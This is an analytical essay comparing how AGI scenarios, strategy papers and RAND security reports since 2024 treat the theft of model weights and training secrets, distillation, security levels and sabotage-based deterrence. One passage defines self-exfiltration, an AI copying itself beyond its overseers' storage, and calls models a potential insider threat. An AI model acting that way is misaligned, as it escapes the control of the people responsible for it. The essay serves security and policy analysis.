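# How AGI scenarios and strategy essays since 2024 treat the theft of AI models

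## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how to compare what authors say about it

Since 2024, researchers and policy writers have published long texts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They discuss how AGI might arrive, who would control it and what governments should do beforehand. Most of these texts have American companies in the lead and China close behind, which raises the question of whether China has to build the technology itself or can steal it. The answers differ widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), expects theft unless the state takes over security. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), count theft among the acts of sabotage that rival powers may commit against each other. In the scenario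 *AI 2027*, China steals a model in early 2027. Other authors leave theft out. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because "theft" can refer to several different losses.

### Weights, secrets and copied abilities

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. For the best models, the file runs to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, singled out this file because it is the product of everything expensive in training: the computing power, the data and the developer's unpublished methods. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the structure of the network before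 training), which the thief might infer from the weights, and chips to run the model on.

RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price a million dollars buys about 200 billion tokens, so even a modest criminal group could make heavy use of a stolen model. A state that wanted many thousands of copies working on AI research around the clock would also need data centres full of chips, which it wouldn't get by stealing the weights. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry group on defending AI companies against state attackers, pointed out that a thief can remove the model's safety training and that the developer loses all control over who uses it.

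Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a developer uses to train better models or train them more cheaply. As a measure of their value, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its 2024 report, cites the finding that better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its example of a secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that makes a raw language model far more usable. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Training models takes chips, data and good engineers, and a thief who lacks them can do little with a secret except sell it to someone better equipped. Some secrets also keep their value for only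 weeks before others discover the same thing.

A rival with few chips should prefer weights, which let it run a very good model on a small scale. A rival with plenty of chips and a strong research staff may gain more from secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider in some respects more valuable than any single model. Secrets are also much easier to smuggle out. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) rates the protection of weights and of secrets on separate scales. He compares one kilobyte of secrets a month with two terabytes of weights, and calls this a factor of about a million, though his figures give about two billion. He estimates that around a thousand employees have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

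In distillation, a rival questions a model as a customer would and trains its own model on the answers, without taking the weights or the method. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this on a large scale. The copy costs much less than the original and, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), is not quite as capable. The rival still needs chips to train and run it. RAND's 2024 report covered the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, so it included distillation. Treating distillation separately from weight theft is clearer, because rivals can distill a model even when its weights are completely secure.

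Few thefts or leaks are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In the best-known criminal case, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage for uploading more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. That case concerned neither weights nor training methods in the narrow sense. In none of these cases did a state steal the weights of a leading model, which is the event the AGI texts argue about. Such a theft may still have happened, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

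Self-exfiltration differs from theft because it has no human thief. Dean defines it as an AI system copying itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. The copied file is the same as in a theft, and some of the same barriers can prevent it, which is one reason Thiergart wants companies to treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. After a theft, a government or a gang controls the model and has plans for it, whereas possibly nobody controls a self-exfiltrated copy. An author can consistently think one of these events likely and the other far-fetched.

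### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer is protected depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by manpower, time and money, and defined five security levels by the class of attacker each should stop. Most later writers use these levels, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
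|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders, who have less money but more access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
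| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The wording is weaker for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers (most of them, at SL2 and SL4), while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends as much on the attacker's priorities as on its skill. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. An intelligence service might therefore fail for years against a company at SL4, then succeed once its government makes AI its top priority. "State-proof security" means protection that would withstand even a top-priority operation, which is roughly SL5.

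RAND built the scale largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed fairly well about what weak attackers can do but much less about strong ones, which are the ones that matter in the AGI texts. RAND also set the budgets before AI systems were good at hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post written after a run of security incidents at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be as capable as some of the best-resourced attackers. If that is even partly right, an attacker with a million dollars can mount a more dangerous attack than in 2024.

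It is also unclear whether anyone can yet build to SL5 and keep working normally. In 2024 RAND judged it "currently not feasible" to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND is more hopeful about a narrow case. It says engineers can use proven technology today to build a site that only runs finished models, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such a site suits a defence ministry better than a company with millions of customers and a research programme. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a general standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

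### Where the leading developers stand

No company publishes its security level, so every rating is an estimate. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for protecting weights, mainly because so many employees could access them, and thought Google might be at level 3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed from her dealings with the companies that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much lower. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the companies at broadly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic. The incidents that prompted the post show how uneven security can be. In April 2026, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to a limited group. They were able to use the model, but the post does not mention any loss of its weights.

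Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for weights along with the model Claude Opus 4. Level 3 is on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic of the companies likens Anthropic's level 4 to RAND's SL5 and considers the industry "much less on track" on weight theft than on misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security first among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically improve".

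These estimates are not audits, and they come from a small group of people who read each other's work. But none of them places any developer at SL4 across the board. By RAND's definitions, this means the leading companies lack reliable protection against an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence service. An author who expects no theft before AGI therefore needs to explain why, for example because security will improve rapidly or because rivals don't much want the weights.

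### Stories, warnings and silence

The AGI texts are mainly scenarios and strategy essays, and a sentence about theft means something different in each. A scenario is a dated story. *AI 2027*, for example, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several years of events. Scenario writers have to decide whether a theft happens in the story. Including one shows that they found it plausible, and perhaps that the plot needed it, but not how likely they thought it was. A story with twenty events, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has about a one per cent chance of coming true as a whole. When scenario writers give odds outside the story, in a supplement or an interview, those odds are better evidence of what they believe than the plot is.

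A strategy essay argues for a policy, and its author may describe a theft in order to prevent it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) thinks it very likely that Chinese intelligence is targeting American AI companies. He quotes a report by the firm Gladstone AI that calls them "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he asks for government-audited data centres and federal vetting of staff wherever companies build the riskiest models. If Congress did as he asked and no theft followed, that would hardly refute him, because his claim is about what happens if nothing changes. He also has reason to dwell on the worst case, while an essayist who opposes state control of AI companies has reason to play theft down.

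Six questions put stories and essays on a common footing:

1. Who steals what from whom? China taking weights and an insider selling a training method have little in common beyond the word.
2. How likely does the author think it is, and on what condition? Many forecasts of theft come with an "unless".
3. When does it happen? Before AI systems can do AI research, a thief gets a product. Afterwards the thief gets something closer to a research staff.
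4. What can the thief then do? Here the chips come in, and an author who skips them has usually overrated the theft.
5. How does the victim respond? It might tighten security, retaliate, or bring the company under government control.
6. What does the author recommend?

Many texts answer none of these questions because they never mention theft. The omission can have at least four explanations. Theft may be outside the text's scope, as in an essay about wages after AGI, and then nothing follows from the omission. Or the author may think theft is unlikely, which is a bold factual bet given the estimates above.

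An author may also think theft is possible but unimportant, usually because the rival will soon have an equally good model anyway. According to The Cipher Brief, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) already matched what OpenAI and Anthropic were selling. If he was right, stealing the models then on sale would have gained China little, though companies also keep unreleased models that may be better. But Thiergart had argued a year earlier that security matters even to a developer with nothing left worth stealing, because rivals have more reason to sabotage each other when they are level.

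Last, the author may assume that somebody has already prevented theft. This assumption is the easiest to miss, and it depends on the most other unstated assumptions. Thiergart holds that companies and government must build SL5 together, unlike the levels below it. If she is right, an author who includes state-proof data centres by 2028 without explaining how they were built is also assuming a large government programme.

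## Mid-2024: Situational Awareness expects theft unless the state takes over security

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and he was raising an investment fund based on his forecasts. He thought AGI could arrive by 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow before long. If so, American companies would soon own the most powerful weapon the country had ever built. The chapter "Lock Down the Labs" covers who else would get it.

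Situational Awareness argues that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made the theft its top priority, unless the American government took charge of security. It makes a stronger claim about algorithmic secrets, one that doesn't depend on an all-out Chinese effort. It predicts that within 12 to 24 months American companies "will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

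### Weights: a conditional claim

Aschenbrenner did not think the theft of weights mattered much in 2024, because GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the methods used to produce them. He thinks that by the time AGI arrives, stealing the weights would let a rival match trillions of dollars of investment. The stolen model could do the work of a research staff or help terrorists and rogue states invent new weapons of mass destruction.

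Aschenbrenner notes that in ordinary times states, and sometimes lesser attackers, had already broken into the isolated computers of an atomic weapons programme, altered Google's source code and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He expects a much greater effort against American developers once Beijing grasps what AGI would be worth, with billions of dollars, thousands of staff and possibly special forces. He thought Google DeepMind's security was perhaps the best in the industry, yet DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. DeepMind had matched that scale to RAND's, and he reads it to mean that a developer needs level 3 to hold off a country like North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against a top-priority operation by the strongest states.

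Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert on the odds of a theft. The expert thinks China would probably still be able to steal the weights after a full private crash programme on security, if the theft were its number one priority. In the expert's view, getting the chance down to single digits would require, more or less, a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and draw on what the National Security Agency (NSA) knows about state attackers.

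That is thin support for the most important number in the chapter. Outsiders can't check who the expert is or how high a probability "likely" stood for. RAND's doubts in the same year about reaching SL5 support the pessimistic half of the estimate, but not the single digits. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record on security is imperfect, and the 22 million files on his list belonged to the government. His reasons make it plausible that private companies can't do the job alone, but he gives much less evidence that a government project could.

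The estimate also applies only if China makes the theft its top priority. The overall chance of theft is the chance that China does so multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds, plus the chance of theft through a lesser effort. If, for illustration, an all-out effort has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 70 per cent chance of beating private security, the chance of theft is 35 per cent, leaving aside lesser efforts. Under a government project that performs as the expert hopes, it is less than 5 per cent. Aschenbrenner in effect puts the chance of an all-out effort close to 100 per cent, since he writes that AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency. He infers this from how much AGI would matter. He has no evidence about Chinese plans, and he thinks the Chinese leadership had probably not yet recognised how much AGI would matter in 2024.

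Time is the other difficulty. Protecting weights from a leading state would take new hardware, redesigned data centres and several rounds of trial and error. Aschenbrenner expected this to take many years, while AGI might be three or four years off. RAND guessed that the missing measures would take about five years, which from 2024 means 2029, two years after his date for AGI. If both dates are right, the United States will be close to superintelligence without the means to protect it. It could then press ahead and let China steal the result, or wait for security to catch up and risk losing its lead.

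### Theft on the cusp of an intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner most fears the theft, just before an intelligence explosion, of a model that can do AI research by itself. Even a thief that had been far behind could run many copies of the model and start its own intelligence explosion, and the United States would lose its lead. He expects the CCP would then go as fast as it could and skip safety precautions, because a lead of even a few months in superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage. The United States would have to rush as well.

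Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a theft would do great harm even if America still finished first. In his view, a country with a lead of one to two years could pause for an extra six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure that its systems do what people want. It could also use them to build defences against whatever new weapons had appeared. A theft would cut that lead to one to two months, too little time for either, and he sees the greatest danger of self-destruction in a neck-and-neck race.

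The argument depends on the thief having enough chips to run many automated researchers. Aschenbrenner supports this premise elsewhere in the series, arguing that China may be able to outbuild the United States because it would find a 100-gigawatt cluster much easier to construct. If China were short of chips when it stole the model, its automated research would be slower and the United States would keep part of its lead. He also assumes that the stolen model would not become obsolete too soon. During an intelligence explosion, the original owner would be replacing its models quickly, so a thief with fewer chips might fall behind again unless it could steal repeatedly.

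He also thinks people underrate the risk of theft from the clusters that run finished models. Developers will have far more chips in these clusters than in those that train new models, and during an intelligence explosion they will want to use all their chips for automated research. The most valuable weights would then be stored at many sites, which he expects to be less well guarded than the training sites.

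### How secrets come to be worth 10 to 100 times the compute

Aschenbrenner considers secrets a more urgent problem than weights, because developers were already working out the methods for AGI in 2024, years before they would have AGI weights to guard. He measures the value of these secrets by how much computing power better methods save. On the trend he uses, methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. A developer whose methods are *t* years ahead can therefore do with one chip what its rival needs 10^(0.5*t*) chips to do, which is about 3 chips for a one-year lead, 10 for two years and 100 for four.

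Aschenbrenner values the secrets at 10 to 100 times the compute because he expects American developers to be years ahead unless they let those secrets leak. The rate of progress behind this estimate is reasonable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Aschenbrenner compares his figure with American export controls on chips, which he thinks raise the cost of computing for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. He complains that Washington was imposing large losses on American investors to gain that factor of three while the companies gave away another factor of three by leaking their secrets.

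The calculation leaves out what he calls the data wall. Developers were running short of text to train on, and he did not expect larger clusters of chips to help much once the text ran out. Developers would need new training methods, perhaps reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or training on data that other models produce. A rival without these methods would be stuck however many chips it bought, so the secrets would be worth more than any multiple of compute, unless the rival could find the methods itself.

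The figure of 10 to 100 depends on that last condition. A secret is worth the time a rival would need to make the same discovery. If that takes four months, the formula gives a value of about 1.5 times the compute, and a successful theft changes little. Aschenbrenner expects it to take years because the leading companies had stopped publishing and academic researchers no longer contributed much at the frontier. Both were true of America in 2024, but we can't infer from them how fast a well-funded Chinese company could make the same discoveries by itself.

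Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people across the companies knew the most important secrets and that the companies hardly vetted anybody. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wrote to practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China already had nightly downloads of all American AI research. If Andreessen was right, the theft Aschenbrenner forecast was already happening, but both men were writing from impressions.

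### What he asks for, and why he thinks it could work

Aschenbrenner wants the companies to start with measures they could take by themselves. They could copy secretive trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could ruin them by talking to a competitor for an hour. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works, so the company could vet and watch those few closely. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because trading firms guard their methods against competitors, who can't threaten an employee's relatives or call on a national intelligence service.

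The later measures would need the government. Data centres, including those that only run finished models, would have no outside connections and would be guarded and fortified like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in the sealed rooms that officials use for classified material. They would need security clearances and would accept constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA would keep testing the defences. These measures are roughly SL5 on RAND's scale.

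Aschenbrenner acknowledges that such a list invites despair, but he argues that American security "only" has to stay ahead of China's current effort. In 2024 that effort was ordinary industrial espionage, which well-run companies could probably resist. As Beijing came to see the importance of AGI, the companies and the government could tighten security to match. This plan depends on noticing in time that China has changed its priorities. An intelligence service has good reason to hide such a change, and hardware that takes years to develop would not be ready in time if work on it began only after the warning.

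Aschenbrenner argues that keeping a lead while working at 90 per cent of full speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He is answering people who told him that strict security would slow American research too much. He sees a collective action problem, because a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone loses ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted it. He also expects the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thinks a sudden one would do more harm than a gradual one. The 10 per cent figure is his own example, though, and he doesn't estimate how much working in sealed rooms and separate compartments would slow research.

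Last, Situational Awareness responds to optimists who believe that America would stay ahead even after a leak. It points to China's capacity to build and argues that a leak would leave little margin for safety. It adds that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal models too, and that the United States tries hard to keep nuclear weapons from such countries even though its own arsenal is far larger.

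Aschenbrenner's historical model is the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Enrico Fermi thought the idea absurd but eventually withheld his measurements on graphite. German physicists had made an error in their own measurements and, with nothing to check them against, rejected graphite and pursued an approach that failed. The story shows how much withholding a single result can matter, but it did not involve guarding that result against German spies. The American bomb project did worse against espionage. Klaus Fuchs and others passed the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union despite military security of the kind Aschenbrenner recommends.

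### The forecast on secrets came due in June 2026

The period of 12 to 24 months ran from June 2025 to June 2026. Aschenbrenner states the forecast twice without qualification, but in a third passage he writes only that, unless security improves, the United States "may well irreversibly supply China" with the breakthroughs in that time. He never says which breakthroughs would count, or how anyone would confirm that the CCP had them.

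The Chinese state is not publicly known to have obtained a leading developer's training methods in those twelve months, or in the twelve before. The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's at Google, which Aschenbrenner calls "probably just the tip of the iceberg". Ding copied files from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, so the theft ended over a year before the forecast. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking between them and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. This information could help a thief build better data centres, but it isn't a method for training a more capable model.

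In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he left the trade-secret counts in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

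The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned the company Ding founded in Shanghai and four others, including MiraclePlus, a start-up programme the department accuses of funding him. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and the Chinese commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

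The case supports only part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It confirms that one employee could take a great deal from the company with perhaps the best security in the industry, and keep doing so for a year. But Aschenbrenner forecast leaks "to the CCP", and prosecutors with subpoena powers and an eleven-day trial could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that the thief had the Chinese government in mind. He may have wanted to get rich from a start-up. Aschenbrenner also counts the power to threaten leakers with prison among the government's advantages, but under ordinary trade-secret law the thief was sentenced to less than a year.

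According to RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026), American agencies say that the distillation by six Chinese companies began by late 2024, "potentially with Chinese government awareness". China rejects the charge. The alleged distillation falls within the forecast's period, but even if it happened, it isn't what Aschenbrenner predicted, since distillation doesn't require anyone's secret methods. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft of trade*. If the agencies are right, China's progress gives less reason to suspect that its companies also stole secrets. Google's security researchers, whom CNN also cites, reported that hackers increasingly target AI models and source code, which suggests interest in stealing them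 but doesn't show that any theft succeeded.

Jacob Coxon, who did research on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026, told a podcast that he was 90 per cent certain that both companies had Chinese spies. He said China could take their advances whenever it liked, so America would gain little by pulling further ahead. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports these remarks in *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, along with a reply from Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who called them irresponsible. Coxon knew the companies from the inside, but researchers don't normally see counter-intelligence files, and his quoted remarks include no evidence for his estimate.

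OpenAI's o1 comes close to testing this reasoning, because Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as part of the coming paradigm. OpenAI used it to train o1 to reason at length, released the model in September 2024 and kept the method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of comparable ability, and published a paper explaining how it was trained. Outsiders can't tell from this whether DeepSeek's researchers made this important breakthrough on their own, followed public hints or had help from a leak. His forecast came true early if a leak helped them, but if they found the method themselves, the secret was worth far less than his estimate of 10 to 100 times.

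The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge his forecast by results. He wrote that a few American companies would pull far ahead unless they leaked their secrets immediately. Chinese developers have since stayed closer than he expected of rivals without those secrets. This could mean that the secrets leaked or that they never gave much of a lead. We would need to know where particular Chinese methods came from to tell which.

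The absence of a publicly known case is only weak evidence against the forecast, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce a leak of secrets. If one such leak in ten becomes public within a few months, someone who gave the forecast a 90 per cent chance and then heard of no case should lower that estimate only to 89 per cent. The forecast has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted, though court cases, defectors or declassified files might change that in later years.

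### Zuckerberg expects theft too, and would publish the weights

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also expected theft, but he recommended releasing models openly. He published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, seven weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay, together with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. He argued that keeping American models closed, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are very good at espionage, a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and most technology companies are far from able to prevent it.

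Closed models would then leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. He also thought closed development would make it more likely that America would not lead at all. He wanted companies to publish their weights and work closely with the American government and its allies, so that those governments would benefit first. In a passage of the essay quoted by Fortune (2025), he also said he wanted to ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies.

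The likelihood of theft alone doesn't support Zuckerberg's conclusion. Publishing a model makes its loss certain, even if theft was already likely. It also gives the model to everyone who could never have stolen it, and gives China each new version on the day of release. Zuckerberg's argument needs at least three more premises, and Aschenbrenner rejects all of them.

Zuckerberg has to assume that American companies will stay easy to steal from, and he thinks policy should adapt to that. Aschenbrenner sees their poor security as a choice that the companies and the government could reverse within a few years, at great expense.

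Zuckerberg also has to assume that exclusive access to a model is worth little. He compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed rivals because so many people improved it. In a market like that, the country that uses a technology best comes out ahead, and a leaked copy does little damage. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects AI to improve itself and to decide wars, so a lead of months could be decisive. Without the intelligence explosion, his case for secrecy would lose most of its force, and Zuckerberg's case for openness would look much stronger.

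Finally, wide access must not be too dangerous. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will be able to use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Aschenbrenner thinks that dozens of rogue states could acquire new weapons of mass destruction. They disagree about whether defenders with more chips can stop an attacker who has the same model and needs to succeed only once, and neither offers evidence that would settle the question.

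Aschenbrenner and Zuckerberg disagreed less about the models that existed in 2024 than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner wrote that it hardly mattered if someone stole GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 was in roughly the same class. He would have minded more that Meta published a detailed account of how it had trained the model. Zuckerberg became more cautious about later models. In a letter of July 2025 he warned that superintelligence might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", as Fortune reports, and said that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. That position is more consistent with Aschenbrenner's view than with Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, because it makes openness depend on how capable the model is. Each man's position also suited his business. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and Aschenbrenner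 was raising money from investors who would profit if his forecasts came true.

### Objections to the argument

In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputes the timetable behind the claims about theft, but not the claims themselves. He argues that expecting AGI by 2027 means taking on faith that language models will learn to reason about unfamiliar problems and stop inventing facts, and that developers will find enough good training data. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that complex knowledge work such as their own would be automated by 2060. He warns that leaders who believe a battle for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything. They might nationalise the companies or shut out foreign researchers, which would damage the collaboration that could make AI safe.

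Much of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that the best model had scored 43 per cent on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 84 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the original version for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). This removes one of his main reasons for thinking that language models can't reason, though it doesn't show that AGI will arrive in 2027.

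His conditional point still holds, because a later date for AGI would change what a government should do. A later date would affect Aschenbrenner's two claims differently. With ten more years, the United States could develop security against state attackers at an ordinary pace, and might never have to choose between handing over superintelligence and waiting. Secrets stolen in 2025 would be largely out of date by the time anyone built AGI, but China would also have ten more years to steal. Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that the easy measures he wants first, such as vetting the few people who know a breakthrough in detail, are worth taking on either timetable.

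Kannegieter's worry about foreign researchers raises a problem that Aschenbrenner hardly considers. Researchers from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States and Americans 37 per cent, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo that Antena 3 cites. Strict clearances could exclude many of the Chinese researchers or persuade them to leave, and some would take what they know to Chinese companies. The slowdown might then be well above 10 per cent, and the vetting would itself cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner could answer that officials can judge individuals without excluding a nationality, but much would depend on how they ran the system.

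Critics also charge that writing of this kind helps to create the race it describes. In their view, an issue becomes a matter of national security only when somebody influential persuades an audience that the nation's survival is at stake. Emergency measures then become acceptable, rivals respond in kind, and governments stop considering joint restraint, which might have protected everyone. The criticism is especially strong against Aschenbrenner, because his answer to fatalism relies on Chinese leaders not yet having understood AGI, and he published a widely read essay explaining why they should care. In his defence, Chinese leaders could learn as much from the companies' own announcements and from the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres. Guarding a model also threatens a rival less than building one faster does, and by his reasoning a secure lead is what gives a country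 room to slow down. But he asks for security as part of an effort to win, so a Chinese government that read the whole series would have little reason to be reassured by the security measures.

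## March 2025: Superintelligence Strategy counts theft as a form of sabotage

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard its models so that it could reach superintelligence first. Nine months later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers would not let any country get that far. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They distance themselves from "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly through superintelligence", which fairly describes Aschenbrenner's plan. They doubt that American companies can keep their models from a determined superpower and advise against an all-out effort to do so. They want security meant to keep those models from terrorists.

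### How the threat of sabotage is meant to keep the peace

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project. If the rival keeps control of its system, it might invent weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear arsenals, and nobody could then resist it. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. The watching state also has the means to stop the project, because the best models depend on enormous data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that understands this should expect others to wreck any bid for dominance before it succeeds.

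*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals should worry most about an intelligence recursion, its term for an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define this as fully autonomous AI research and development in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics written six months after the paper. A rival may tolerate being a few months behind while people do the research, but once AI systems do it, a rival that far behind might never catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it and act.

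MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas a state following MAIM attacks first to stop a project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. A state would normally start near the bottom, so that the other side could back down before missiles were used. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want rival powers to tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres far from cities and to let each other inspect them.

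In a list of questions and answers, *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks on anyone's data centres and says it is describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the prediction and the advice are hard to separate. The distinction matters for theft because the ladder is a prediction that states will steal weights, among other things, while the chapter on security is advice to American companies and their government about how hard to resist.

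### Where theft stands on the ladder

The paper's drawing of the ladder puts stealing model weights on the same step as covert sabotage, above ordinary espionage and below open cyberattacks. The classification appears only in that drawing. When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss sabotage in the text, they describe ways to damage a project and don't explain why copying a model also counts as sabotage.

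The drawing may rank hostile acts by how much they would provoke the victim. An American government would presumably be angrier about the theft of the country's best model than about a spy who reported on the developer's plans, and angrier still if someone openly shut down a data centre. If so, theft and covert sabotage share a step because they are about equally provocative, even if they achieve different things.

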